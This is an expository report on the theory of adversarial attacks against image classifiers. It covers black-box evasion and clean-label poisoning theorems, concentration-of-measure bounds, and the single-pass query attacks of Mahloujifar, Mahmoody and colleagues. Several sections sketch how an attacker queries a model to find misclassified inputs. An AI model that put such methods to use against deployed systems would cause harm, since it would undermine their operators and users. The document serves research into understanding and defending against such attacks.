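# Whether any robustness technique can defeat attacks that treat the classifier and the learner as black boxes

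## What the attacks may do and what a defence must prevent

Adversarial robustness is the study of whether a trained model keeps giving right answers when someone is trying to make it give wrong ones. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as labelling pictures of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. In 2013 two groups of researchers independently found ways to compute tiny changes to an input, often too small for a person to see, that change the label. Researchers then developed defences, and attacks on those defences. In its taxonomy of such attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a history of defences that seemed to work against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

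*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that the attacker always wins, at least under certain conditions. The attacker only sends inputs to the classifier and reads its outputs, then uses them to find, for almost any input, a small change that makes the classifier get it wrong. A companion theorem covers attacks that change the training data instead, and it treats the learning algorithm as a black box too. Neither proof assumes anything about how the classifier works, so they appear to cover every defence, including those not yet invented.

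No robustness technique can defeat these attacks when certain premises hold about things such as the data, how changes are measured and how often the classifier errs before any attack. Real tasks are not guaranteed to satisfy those premises, so whether a defence can succeed depends more on the task than on how clever the defence is.

### One digit classifier

Take a classifier for small greyscale pictures of digits, 28 pixels by 28. An input x is then a list of n = 784 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. The concept c is the function that gives every input its true label, which for digits means, roughly, the label people would agree on. A learning algorithm, or learner, L receives m training examples, each a picture x with its label c(x), and outputs a trained classifier h, the hypothesis. The inputs on which h and c disagree make up the error region:

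E = { x : h(x) ≠ c(x) }

The initial error is the probability that an unmodified picture drawn from the data source falls in E. Suppose it is 1%, which is decent for a classifier by ordinary standards.

The proofs need c to have a value for every input, even a grey smear, and they assume that it does. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which used human labellers, adds a garbage class for pictures that nobody could call a digit.

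In an evasion attack, the attacker takes a test picture x, which the classifier would probably get right, and submits a nearby picture x′ instead. The budget b caps the distance between the two. In a poisoning attack, the attacker leaves the test picture alone and replaces some of the m training examples before the classifier is trained, and the budget caps the number of replacements. The poisoner in Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem uses only correctly labelled replacements, so rechecking the labels will not reveal the attack. The poisoner can aim to make the learned hypothesis worse overall or to make it fail on a single chosen picture.

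### What the attacker may ask

A black-box attacker has oracle access to a component, meaning it can submit inputs and see the outputs but not the inner workings. In the evasion theorem, the attacker has three oracles: h returns the classifier's label for any picture, c returns the true label, and a sampler returns fresh random pictures from the same source as the test data. The poisoner has c and the sampler, but has the learner L in place of h, so it can run L on any training set and test the resulting hypothesis.

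This restriction makes the result stronger, because an attack that uses so little information about h works against any h with enough initial error. Hiding the model's weights or adding a new kind of layer does not weaken the attack.

Access to c is unusual, because security researchers usually mean something narrower by "black-box". In NIST's definition, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most query the trained model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They started with a small set of pictures (ten of each digit, in their example), had a remote model label them, and trained a substitute model on the answers. They then used the substitute to choose more pictures to query. Once it imitated the remote model well enough, they designed adversarial pictures against the substitute,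 whose internals they could see, and sent those to the remote model. That model, a network on the servers of a company named MetaMind, misclassified 84.24% of them, and the attack never needed an oracle for the true labels.

Later work restricted the attacker further, and the attacks still worked. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) covers attackers who have a limited number of queries, see only part of the model's output, or see only the final label. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

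Mahloujifar and Mahmoody describe their black-box condition as similar to Papernot's. The two are similar in the access they give to h, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker can also look up true labels. This is plausible for digits, since anyone can say what a picture shows, though not the enormous number of times the proof may require. For a medical scan that came from no real patient, perhaps nobody knows the true label. Whether an attacker needs true labels at all depends on how success is defined.

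### Three meanings of success

Researchers have used the phrase "adversarial example" for at least three different things, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them out. In each case a random input x arrives, the attacker may move it to any x′ within distance b, and the adversarial risk is the probability that some such x′ meets a condition on h(x′). Only the condition differs:

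- Error region: Pr[ some x′ within b of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]
- Corrupted instance: Pr[ some x′ within b of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x) ]
- Prediction change: Pr[ some x′ within b of x has h(x′) ≠ h(x) ]

Under the error-region condition, an attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels x′ itself. The corrupted-instance condition treats x′ as a damaged copy of x, so the attack succeeds if the classifier fails to recover the original label. Under prediction change, the attack succeeds if the classifier's prediction on x′ differs from its prediction on x, whether or not either is correct. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still sets out its definitions this way. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorems use the error-region definition, and "adversarial risk" without a qualifier refers to that definition.

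A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose each input is a number whose true label is "positive" from 0 upwards and "negative" below 0. The classifier is perfect, so h = c, and an attacker with budget 0.2 moves the input from 0.1 to −0.1. The classifier's answer changes from "positive" to "negative", which counts as a prediction change. It also counts as a corrupted-instance success, because the original input was positive. But the classifier is right that −0.1 is negative, so the attack fails in the error-region sense. Every attack on a perfect classifier fails in this sense, because such a classifier has no error region.

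If the classifier is flawed, with its boundary shifted to −0.2, it still answers "positive" after the same move from 0.1 to −0.1. That answer is now wrong, and all three verdicts reverse.

| Classifier answers "positive" from | Move | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 0.1 to −0.1 | no | yes | yes |
| −0.2 | 0.1 to −0.1 | yes | no | no |
| 0.05 | 0.1 to 0.02 | yes | yes | yes |
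| 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.06 | no | no | yes |

In the last row the attacker has actually corrected the classifier's mistake, and under prediction change that still counts as a win.

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions that together remove the disagreement. Initial correctness, h(x) = c(x), means the classifier was right before the attack. Truth proximity, c(x′) = c(x), means the change is too small to alter the true label. Truth proximity alone makes error region and corrupted instance agree, and initial correctness alone makes corrupted instance and prediction change agree, so when both hold, all three senses pick out the same attacks. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, expect the senses to coincide in natural settings such as image classification, which seems fair for changes that nobody can see.

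Where the conditions fail, the gap can be very wide. Diochnos and colleagues worked out formulas for a simple rule over random bits, which gives "yes" only when every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true list has 5 bits and the learner outputs a list of 100 that includes those 5. The learned rule gives "no" almost always and is wrong about 3% of the time. It looks very robust, because an attacker who wants to change its answer has to turn on every listed bit that is 0, about 50 flips on average. But the attacker can make the rule wrong by turning on only the 5 bits on the true list, which takes two or three flips on average. The right answer is then "yes", and the rule still gives "no".

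Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, also favour the error-region sense, which they call "exact in the ball". They call the corrupted-instance sense "constant in the ball". Their example is parity, where the label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping one of those bits also flips the true label. With a budget of a single bit, the true concept therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, even though it labels every input correctly. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) covers the extreme case in which the attacker can reach the whole space. The best classifier in the corrupted-instance sense then gives every input the same label, while the best in the error-region sense is the true concept, c.

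The error-region sense is difficult to use in practice because scoring an attack requires c(x′), the true label of a picture the attacker created. The corrupted-instance sense requires only c(x), which comes with the test set. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this dependence on a labelling oracle is why researchers customarily study a relaxed version, which assumes that no small change alters the true label.

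Tramèr and colleagues also tested this on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and excessively robust models still answered 3. Then they took a model with certificates for 87% of the test pictures. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters a particular prediction, and here the budget let every pixel change by up to 0.4. They altered digits by hand within that budget and showed the results to people. The model agreed with the people on 12% of these pictures, no better than guessing. An automated version of the attack was weaker and left agreement at 60%. Every certificate remained valid because the model's predictions did not change, even when the correct answer did. The handmade pictures changed people's labels 88% of the time with a budget of 0.4, but only 26% of the time with a budget of 0.3.

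*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. By that definition, redrawing a 3 as a 5 isn't an attack on the classifier. The objection has some force against the 2018 theorems, because their attacker may cross the true boundary on the way into the error region. The theorems therefore don't guarantee a mistake on a picture that still shows the same digit. However, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody base their existence proof on concentration of measure, the property that every set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost all points in the space, and they show in an appendix that this property also limits robustness when it is defined by prediction change.

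Most of this argument does not apply to poisoning, because the attacker does not change the test picture. The picture therefore has one true label, and an attack on a chosen picture succeeds if h gets that label wrong.

### Three ways to measure a change

Everything so far leaves open what "within b" means. Three distances matter for the digit classifier:

- Hamming distance is the number of pixels that differ.
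- Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- Maximum-norm distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

The Hamming, Euclidean and maximum-norm distances rank attacks very differently. If an attacker turns 20 pixels from black to white, the Hamming distance is 20 out of a possible 784, the Euclidean distance is √20, or about 4.5, and the maximum-norm distance is 1, the largest possible. If an attacker instead shifts every pixel by 0.1, the Hamming distance is 784, the Euclidean distance is 2.8, and the maximum-norm distance is only 0.1. A person would probably notice the 20 white pixels first.

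Mahloujifar and Mahmoody measure both attacks in Hamming distance, which counts the input coordinates changed in evasion and the training examples changed in poisoning. Much of the work on defending image classifiers uses the other two distances. A defence that holds for maximum-norm changes of 0.1 offers no assurance against an attacker who can repaint 20 pixels. Nor does a theorem about repainting pixels by itself refute that defence.

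### Attacks that exist and attacks that someone can find

The three formulas require only that some suitable x′ exists. They are silent on how anyone would find it. Diochnos and colleagues proved an existence result of this sort for inputs made of uniformly random bits. Whatever the concept and whatever the classifier, if the initial error is 1% then fewer than 1.52√n flips are enough to bring the adversarial risk up to one half. With 784 bits that means at most 42 flips. (Pictures of digits are nothing like random bits, so this is an illustration and not a measurement.)

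But there are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 784, and knowing that one of them works doesn't tell an attacker which. Cryptography relies on the same difficulty, since a cipher's key exists but nobody can search through all the candidates in time. A defender could likewise accept that almost every picture has a misclassified neighbour, and hope to build the classifier so that finding the neighbour is computationally infeasible.

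The title of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's paper raises that hope, but their theorem rules it out for one broad class of data. When the inputs follow a product distribution, meaning that their coordinates are independent, their attacker finds the misclassified neighbours in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. Theorists count such algorithms as efficient, unlike those whose running time grows like 2ⁿ, which soon becomes too long for any computer.

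An attack can run in polynomial time and still be too slow to use. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on the running time grows with n¹², which is about 5 × 10³⁴ for n = 784, before counting the other factors. This is an upper limit from a proof that wasn't optimised for speed, but nobody is going to run the attack in that form. The result matters because it rules out a kind of guarantee. On such data, as long as enough initial error remains, no defender can prove a classifier safe from small Hamming changes by arguing that those changes are hard to find. Attacks like Papernot's are practical to run today, but there is no proof that they'll work on the next model.

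## The proof that nearly every input lies near an error

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that when inputs come from a concentrated space, nearly every input has a misclassified neighbour. The proof takes about ten lines and uses only one property of the classifier, the size of its error region.

### Growing the error region

Start with any set S of inputs and a budget b. The b-expansion of S, written S_b, contains S and everything within distance b of it:

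S_b = { x : d(x, y) ≤ b for some y in S }

When S is the error region E, its expansion E_b contains exactly the inputs that an attacker with budget b can turn into errors. The adversarial risk is therefore P(E_b), the probability that a random input is in E_b. A classifier's robustness depends on how fast its error region grows as b increases.

The concentration function α describes the slowest growth that a space allows. Consider every set that holds at least half the probability, expand each one by b, and see how much probability is still outside. The largest leftover is α(b):

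α(b) = max { 1 − P(S_b) : P(S) ≥ 1/2 }

In a concentrated space, α(b) is close to zero even when b is small compared with the distance between two typical inputs. The function depends on the data distribution and the choice of distance, not on the classifier or the labels.

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of inputs. The definition of α covers only sets with probability at least one half, so it does not apply directly to E. The proof handles this case in two steps.

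1. Pick a budget b₁ for which α(b₁) is below 1%. Call an input safe if it lies farther than b₁ from every error, and suppose that at least half of all inputs were safe. Expanding the safe set by b₁ would then cover more than 99% of the space. A set that large must overlap the error region, which holds 1%, so some error would lie within b₁ of a safe input. That contradicts the meaning of "safe". So fewer than half of all inputs are safe, and E expanded by b₁ holds more than half the probability.
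2. The definition of α now applies to this expanded set. Pick b₂ so that α(b₂) is at most 1%, and expand again. At most 1% of inputs remain outside. Every input inside is within b₂ of a point that is itself within b₁ of an error, so it is within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

With a budget of b₁ + b₂, the adversarial risk is at least 99%. The same argument works for any initial error ε and any remainder γ, as long as α(b₁) < ε and α(b₂) ≤ γ.

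### How many pixels it takes

To get numbers out of this, one needs a bound on how sets grow in a particular space. For product distributions under Hamming distance, Mahloujifar and colleagues use a 1995 inequality of the mathematician Michel Talagrand:

P(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / P(S)

It holds for sets of any size, so one can apply it to the error region in a single step. With P(S) = 0.01, the right-hand side reaches 0.99 when exp(−b²/n) = 0.0001, which gives b = √(n ln 10,000), or about 3.03√n. For the digit classifier, with n = 784, that is 85 pixels. (The two-step route gives a weaker answer here, about 129 pixels, because each step costs √(n ln 200).)

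| Input | Coordinates | Changes, from 1% error to 99% | Share of coordinates | Changes, from one-in-a-billion error to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale | 784 | about 85 | 10.8% | about 141 |
| 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | about 168 | 5.5% | about 279 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | about 1,177 | 0.8% | about 1,953 |

The number of changes grows like √n, so the share of coordinates the attacker must change shrinks like 1/√n. The largest picture in the table has 192 times as many coordinates as the smallest but needs only 14 times as many changes.

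The last column shows that greater accuracy can add only a little robustness. Cutting the error on digits from 1% to one in a billion, a factor of ten million, raises the attacker's guaranteed budget only from 85 pixels to 141, because the formula depends on the error only through its logarithm.

Coin flips show where the √n comes from. A string of 784 random bits contains 392 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 14, which is √n/2. Suppose a classifier errs only on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, those with fewer than about 359. An attacker can turn a typical string into an error by changing about 33 ones to zeros. Only the 1% of strings with the most ones, above roughly 425, require more than about 65 changes.

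No defender can do better than this on random bits. Diochnos and colleagues rely on a theorem from the 1960s which shows that sets of this shape, called Hamming balls, expand more slowly than any others of the same size. They calculate that raising the error from 1% to 99% takes about 2.34√n flips, or 65 to 66 here. Talagrand's bound of 85 is only about 30% higher, and it covers every product distribution.

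The table is exact for independent coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match, so the table is only suggestive for real images, and researchers have had to measure whether image data concentrate enough for the theorem to matter.

### Lévy families

Independence is only one way to get concentration. A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which

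α(b) ≤ k₁ exp(−k₂ b² n)

for two constants k₁ and k₂ that stay the same as n grows. The mathematician Paul Lévy first noticed the effect on spheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues also list Gaussian data, the solid cube and ball under Euclidean distance, product distributions under Hamming distance, random permutations and random rotations. In any of these spaces, the budget that takes the error from ε to 1 − γ is about

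b = ( √ln(k₁/ε) + √ln(k₁/γ) ) / √(k₂ n)

The published theorem puts both logarithms under one root, which gives a smaller budget than its proof supports. This report uses two separate roots, as the proof requires. The budget grows with n at the same rate in both versions.

The 1/√n in this formula agrees with the √n in the pixel count once both are on the same scale. The definition of a Lévy family uses a scale on which typical distances are around 1. Hamming distances run up to n, so they are divided by n to fit this scale, and 85 pixels out of 784 becomes 0.108. Multiplying by n turns 1/√n into √n.

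### Earlier and parallel theorems

Several groups proved results of this kind in 2018. The concentration theorem recovers three of them, for spheres, Gaussian inputs and bit strings, with somewhat worse constants.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) supplements the sphere result with experiments in which a network learned to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. Yet from a random point on the inner sphere, an attack that stayed on that sphere reached an error after moving 0.18 on average. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

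Gilmer and colleagues' theorem explains why nearly every input lies near an error. On a sphere, an error region of a given size is farthest on average from other points when it is a cap around a pole. If the pole is at height 1, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down to 0.98 in three dimensions. In 500 dimensions, it reaches down to about 0.10, close to the equator, where most of the surface lies. Even for a cap, the average distance to an error therefore shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Changing the architecture gained almost nothing on this task, as the errors of all 60 networks were about as far away as the theorem allows.

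*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator turns d random Gaussian numbers into a picture. Moving the numbers by a distance of 1 moves the picture by at most L. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, at least 80% of them are within a distance of 2L of a picture with a different label. By comparison, a typical picture has length about √d. Two accurate classifiers will also usually share a perturbation that changes both answers, which helps explain why Papernot's attack through a substitute model worked.

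The argument of Fawzi and colleagues also applies to human vision, since a person who labels pictures is a classifier. They point out that if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with many random inputs. People do seem to cope with small changes to pictures, which I take as a serious reason to doubt the premise.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the requirement of an initial error. They use the corrupted-instance sense of success, under which even a perfect classifier can fail. In exchange, they need each class to be spread thinly over the cube of possible pictures. If U is the highest density of a class, and the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, then with probability at least

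1 − 2U exp(−b²/n)

a picture from the class is either misclassified already or becomes so after b pixel changes. For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U = 1, and 65 changes out of 784 are enough for 99%. But suppose every pixel in the class stays in the darker half of its range. Then U is 2⁷⁸⁴ and the formula asks for 656 changes, which is most of the picture.

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) states the limit in terms of σ, the natural noise level within a class. The theorem covers Gaussian classes and others that satisfy a similar inequality. The critical attack budget is σ√(2 ln(1/error)), or about 3.03σ when the classifier errs on 1% of the class. At twice that budget, at most 1% of the class is still safe from attack.

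### Where the guarantee stops

A classifier with no errors has no error region to expand, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Some classifiers do reach zero error on simple tasks. Diochnos and colleagues trained a textbook algorithm on about 7,000 examples of rules over 100 random bits, and it recovered every rule of one to eight bits exactly. Gilmer and colleagues trained a small network, whose design suited spheres, on an unlimited supply of new points, and it learned the boundary well enough to have no adversarial examples.

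That second success was fragile. With a training set of one million points, the same network still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but adversarial examples came back. The same happened when Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution and trained it for another 1,000 steps, because ordinary training lowers the average loss and can make the rarest cases worse. So a defender can't use a test set to confirm that a network qualifies for the zero-error exception, because a network with a tiny error rate, to which the theorem still applies, can also make no mistakes on the test set.

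The proof also depends only on the probability of E, not on how the labels are arranged, so a task with widely separated classes gets the same bound as one with random labels. The bound describes the error region most favourable to the defender, and real error regions can lie much closer to the data. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region that held 1% of the data and lay at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance was 1.3. The network's error rate alone does not explain that vulnerability, so a better defence could have increased the distance without correcting any ordinary mistakes.

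The theorem lets the attacker change 85 pixels, but Tramèr and colleagues needed only 20 to turn a 3 into a 5. An attacker with 85 pixels can redraw the digit, so for images this small the theorem is weak evidence of attacks that people would miss. It is more worrying for large pictures, where changing 1,177 of 150,528 colour values affects at most 2.3% of the pixels. A person might notice the specks but would probably still recognise the object.

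The choice of distance matters even more. Suppose all pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier errs exactly when the top-left pixel is below 0.01. Its initial error is 1%. An attacker who may repaint one pixel can turn every picture into an error. An attacker who may shift every pixel by up to 0.1 succeeds only when the top-left pixel starts below 0.11, so the adversarial risk is 11% however large the picture is. Shafahi and colleagues found the same weakness in their own bounds for the cube under maximum-norm distance, and showed that it is not just a flaw in the proof. The existence theorem can therefore still allow effective defences against maximum-norm changes, even when the data satisfy its independence condition.

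Later work has extended the theorem in some directions without removing these limits. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* applies the argument to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The region with that label may be small, but reaching it takes little extra change. With 784 independent coordinates, Talagrand's bound places 99% of inputs within about 65 changes of a region that holds half the probability, and within about 95 of one that holds a thousandth. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses concentration on the group of rotations to prove that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights, which is a narrower claim than one about every classifier.

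Other authors stress how much the proof depends on its assumption about the data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) treats isoperimetry, the geometric property behind many concentration results, as an extra condition that a distribution may not meet. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues surveyed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* (2023) and found that most formal results rest on simple artificial distributions with unrealistic assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry" and expresses doubt that it alone explains practical adversarial examples.

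*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether an error exists nearby from whether a given procedure can find it. The concentration proof establishes only that a nearby error exists, because it proceeds by contradiction and does not construct a misclassified picture.

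## The efficient attack on any classifier

For inputs with independent coordinates, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody turned the existence proof into a search. Their attacker goes through a picture's pixels once, in a fixed order, and changes some of them, almost always producing a picture that the classifier gets wrong. They call this computational concentration of measure, meaning that an efficient algorithm can find the nearby points that ordinary concentration guarantees exist.

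### One pass through the pixels

The attacker first combines the classifier h and the true labelling c into a test, f(x), which equals 1 if h mislabels x and 0 otherwise. The average of f over random pictures is the initial error, ε.

Suppose the attacker has fixed the first few pixels and lets the sampler fill in the rest at random. The running chance is the probability that the finished picture is an error. Before the first pixel it is ε, say 1%. After the last pixel it is either 0 or 1, and the attacker wants it to be 1. The attacker can estimate it at any point in between by completing the picture at random many times, submitting each completion to h and c, and counting the errors.

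The attack has a threshold τ, which is about 1/√n when the initial error is sizeable and proportionally smaller when the initial error is small. At each pixel the attacker follows three rules:

1. If some value of the pixel would raise the running chance by at least τ, use the value that raises it most.
2. Otherwise, if the pixel's original value would lower the running chance by at least τ, replace it with the best value available. There is always a value that doesn't lower the chance, because the current chance is the average over all the values the pixel might take.
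3. Otherwise, keep the original value.

In the earlier example of 784 coin flips, the classifier errs only on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. Setting the first bit to 0 raises the running chance from 1% to about 1.1%. The proof sets τ to about 0.00008 here, so this gain is easily large enough, and the attacker writes 0. The attacker does the same for roughly the first 150 bits, by which point the running chance is above 99.9% and another 0 adds too little to justify a change. About half of those bits were already 0, so the attacker changes about 80 bits in total, including a few later on. Someone who knew the classifier's weakness could succeed by changing about 33, but this attacker never works it out.

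### Why the search succeeds

Replacements never lower the running chance, so it can only end at 0 if the kept pixels together lower it by the full ε. Each kept pixel changes it by less than τ, since otherwise one of the first two rules would have applied. The kept pixels also don't lower it on average, because the possible rises and falls at each pixel balance out and the second rule removes the largest falls.

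Azuma's inequality is a standard bound on sums of this kind. If each of n steps has size at most τ and averages zero given everything before it, then the probability that they add up to −s or less is at most

exp(−s² / (2nτ²))

The attack fails only if the kept pixels add up to −ε or less, which happens with probability at most exp(−ε²/(2nτ²)). Because balanced steps mostly cancel, n of them typically add up to about τ√n instead of τn, so a threshold of order 1/√n is small enough.

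The expected number of replacements is also limited to at most (1 − ε)/τ. If the attacker left every pixel alone, the running chance would stay at ε on average. Each replacement adds at least τ to that average, and a probability can't exceed 1. A smaller threshold makes failure rarer but allows more replacements.

### An attack borrowed from coin tossing

The method comes from cryptography. In a coin-tossing protocol, n parties who don't trust each other each send a message, and a public rule turns the messages into a bit. An attacker tries to control the bit by corrupting some of the parties. In the 1980s Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial showed that a majority vote withstands about √n corruptions, and they conjectured that no protocol does better. David Lichtenstein, Linial and Michael Saks proved this in 1989 for parties that each send one bit. Yael Tauman Kalai, Ilan Komargodski and Ran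 Raz extended the proof in 2018 to single messages of any length. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2020) extended it to parties that send many messages.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody replaced the parties with pixels and the outcome "heads" with "the classifier is wrong". They couldn't use Kalai and colleagues' attack unchanged because it takes exponential time and doesn't always let the attacker choose which way to push the result.

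Haitner and Karidi-Heller give an example of the second problem. Each of n parties sends 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the result is 1 only if every message is 1, which happens about 37% of the time. An attacker who must choose whom to corrupt before seeing the messages can't raise that above about 61%, even by corrupting half of the parties, because the other half may still send a zero. An attacker who sees each message first only has to replace the zeros, and there is one on average. An evasion attacker is like this second attacker because it already has the picture.

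### The guarantee in numbers

For initial error ε and target error ρ, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that the attack changes on average at most

(2/ε) · √( n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)) )

coordinates. With n = 784, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, this comes to about 12,900. The picture has only 784 pixels, so the guarantee is empty. An attacker allowed to change every pixel could simply submit a different picture that the classifier gets wrong.

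The factor 1/ε, which is 100 here, weakens the guarantee. For 784 pixels, the guarantee is meaningful only if the initial error is above 16%. With an initial error of 1%, the input must have more than about 212,000 coordinates, so the guarantee is empty for an ordinary 224 × 224 colour picture, which has 150,528. The attack may still succeed when the guarantee is empty, since on the coin flips it needed only about 80 changes.

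The proved running time is of order

n¹² · ℓ / (ε(1 − ρ))⁵

where ℓ is the number of bits that describe one coordinate. The high power of n comes from the sampling. Errors in the estimates pile up over n pixels, so each estimate has to be accurate to roughly ε(1 − ρ)/n². The proof allows for a cost that grows with the fifth power of that accuracy, which gives n¹⁰, and the remaining n² comes from handling n pixels in each of n steps.

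This bound is loose, but the procedure itself is also impractical. For the digit classifier, it needs about 10¹⁵ random completions per estimate and 23 million candidate values per pixel, although a typical greyscale pixel has only 256 levels. The total is more than 10²⁵ queries.

In the abstract of their 2018 preprint, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody write of "strong barriers" to computational robustness. In the version published in 2019, they write "some barriers" and limit the evasion result to "specific metric probability spaces". The later wording seems fairer to me.

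### Multiplying the chance instead of adding to it

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed the factor 1/ε with an algorithm called MUCIO ("MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer"). It makes the same single pass but measures gains as ratios. The attacker intervenes if some value would multiply the running chance by at least e^λ, or if the original value would divide it by at least that factor.

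The older attack's threshold of 0.00008 has to be that small because the running chance starts at only 1%, and a few larger falls could reduce it to zero. But the attacker keeps the same threshold after the chance has climbed to 50%, and may then make changes that hardly raise it. MUCIO reduces this problem by raising the threshold as the chance grows. For the digit classifier, the threshold is about 11% of the current chance, which is a tenth of a percentage point at the start and more than five points at 50%.

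Tracking the logarithm of the running chance gives the number of changes, assuming for now that the attacker knows every running chance exactly.

- The chance never reaches 0, because a value that would take it there triggers a replacement. It therefore ends at 1, and its logarithm climbs by exactly ln(1/ε) in total.
- Each replacement adds at least λ to the logarithm, compared with what the attacker would otherwise have.
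- Each kept pixel costs at most λ²/2 on average. For example, if the chance is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%, its average doesn't move, but its logarithm loses 0.005 on average.

Together these give

λ · (expected replacements) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε)

and therefore

expected replacements ≤ ln(1/ε)/λ + nλ/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln(1/ε)/n), where it equals

√( 2n · ln(1/ε) )

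For 784 pixels and a 1% error, that is about 85 changes. Talagrand's bound also gave 85, but as a budget that covers 99% of inputs, whereas MUCIO's figure is an average over all inputs. The match is partly a coincidence of aiming for 99% from a starting error of 1%. With the same threshold, a second bound in the paper puts at least 99% of inputs within about 170 changes.

| Coordinates | Older attack, guaranteed average | MUCIO, idealized average |
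|---|---|---|
| 784 | about 12,900 (more than all of them) | about 85 |
| 3,072 | about 25,500 (more than all of them) | about 168 |
| 150,528 | about 178,600 (more than all of them) | about 1,177 |
| 1,000,000 | about 460,000 (46%) | about 3,035 (0.3%) |

Both columns assume an initial error of 1%, and the older attack aims for a final error of 99%.

A real attacker can only estimate the running chance, which is hard when the chance is small. If it falls to one in a billion, billions of completions may not produce a single error. Etesami and colleagues therefore let the attacker give up when the chance drops too far below ε, and they prove that this rarely happens. The number of changes stays of order √(n · ln(1/(εδ))), where δ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail. This is the best possible up to a constant factor. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, so the attack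 stays efficient even when the initial error ε is as small as one over any fixed power of n. The older guarantee already gives no useful bound when ε is around 1/√n.

MUCIO is not a practical attack either, because the proof's settings require more than 10²⁰ candidate values for each pixel of a digit. It adds to the older result by showing that defenders can't rely on the search being difficult, even when the classifier is very accurate, if the coordinates are independent and the attacker has a budget of order √n changes.

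### Other distances

The same bound holds when changes to some coordinates count more than others, provided that the squares of the weights add up to n. Etesami and colleagues also extended the result to Gaussian inputs, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. Their attacker converts each Gaussian number into n coin flips, since the number of heads in many flips is roughly Gaussian. The attacker then runs MUCIO on the resulting n² flips and converts the answer back. MUCIO changes on the order of n flips, and each one shifts a number by about 1/√n, so the total change is of order √n. By comparison, the absolute values in a typical Gaussian input add up to about 0.8n.

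For Euclidean distance the result is weaker. MUCIO changes about √n coordinates, and in a Gaussian input hardly any coordinate is large, so the Euclidean distance comes to about n^(1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The existence theorem gives a distance that doesn't grow with n. If a classifier errs on 1% of Gaussian inputs with unit variance, then 99% of inputs lie within a Euclidean distance of 4.65 of an error. Etesami and colleagues say that their bound is not tight. At distances between a constant and n^(1/4), errors exist, but their theorem doesn't show that anyone can find them efficiently, so a defence based on the difficulty of the search could still work.

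Pure mathematicians still study processes of this sort. *A Generalisation of the Concentration-of-Measure Phenomenon with Applications to Intersection Problems* (2026) proves a broader form of concentration by going through the coordinates in order and biasing those that have a large effect on reaching the target set. The result doesn't extend the attack to new kinds of data.

### Why the attacker must query distant pictures

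Etesami and colleagues prove that, for some error regions, an attacker who simply tries small changes to the original picture until the classifier gets one wrong needs exponentially many queries.

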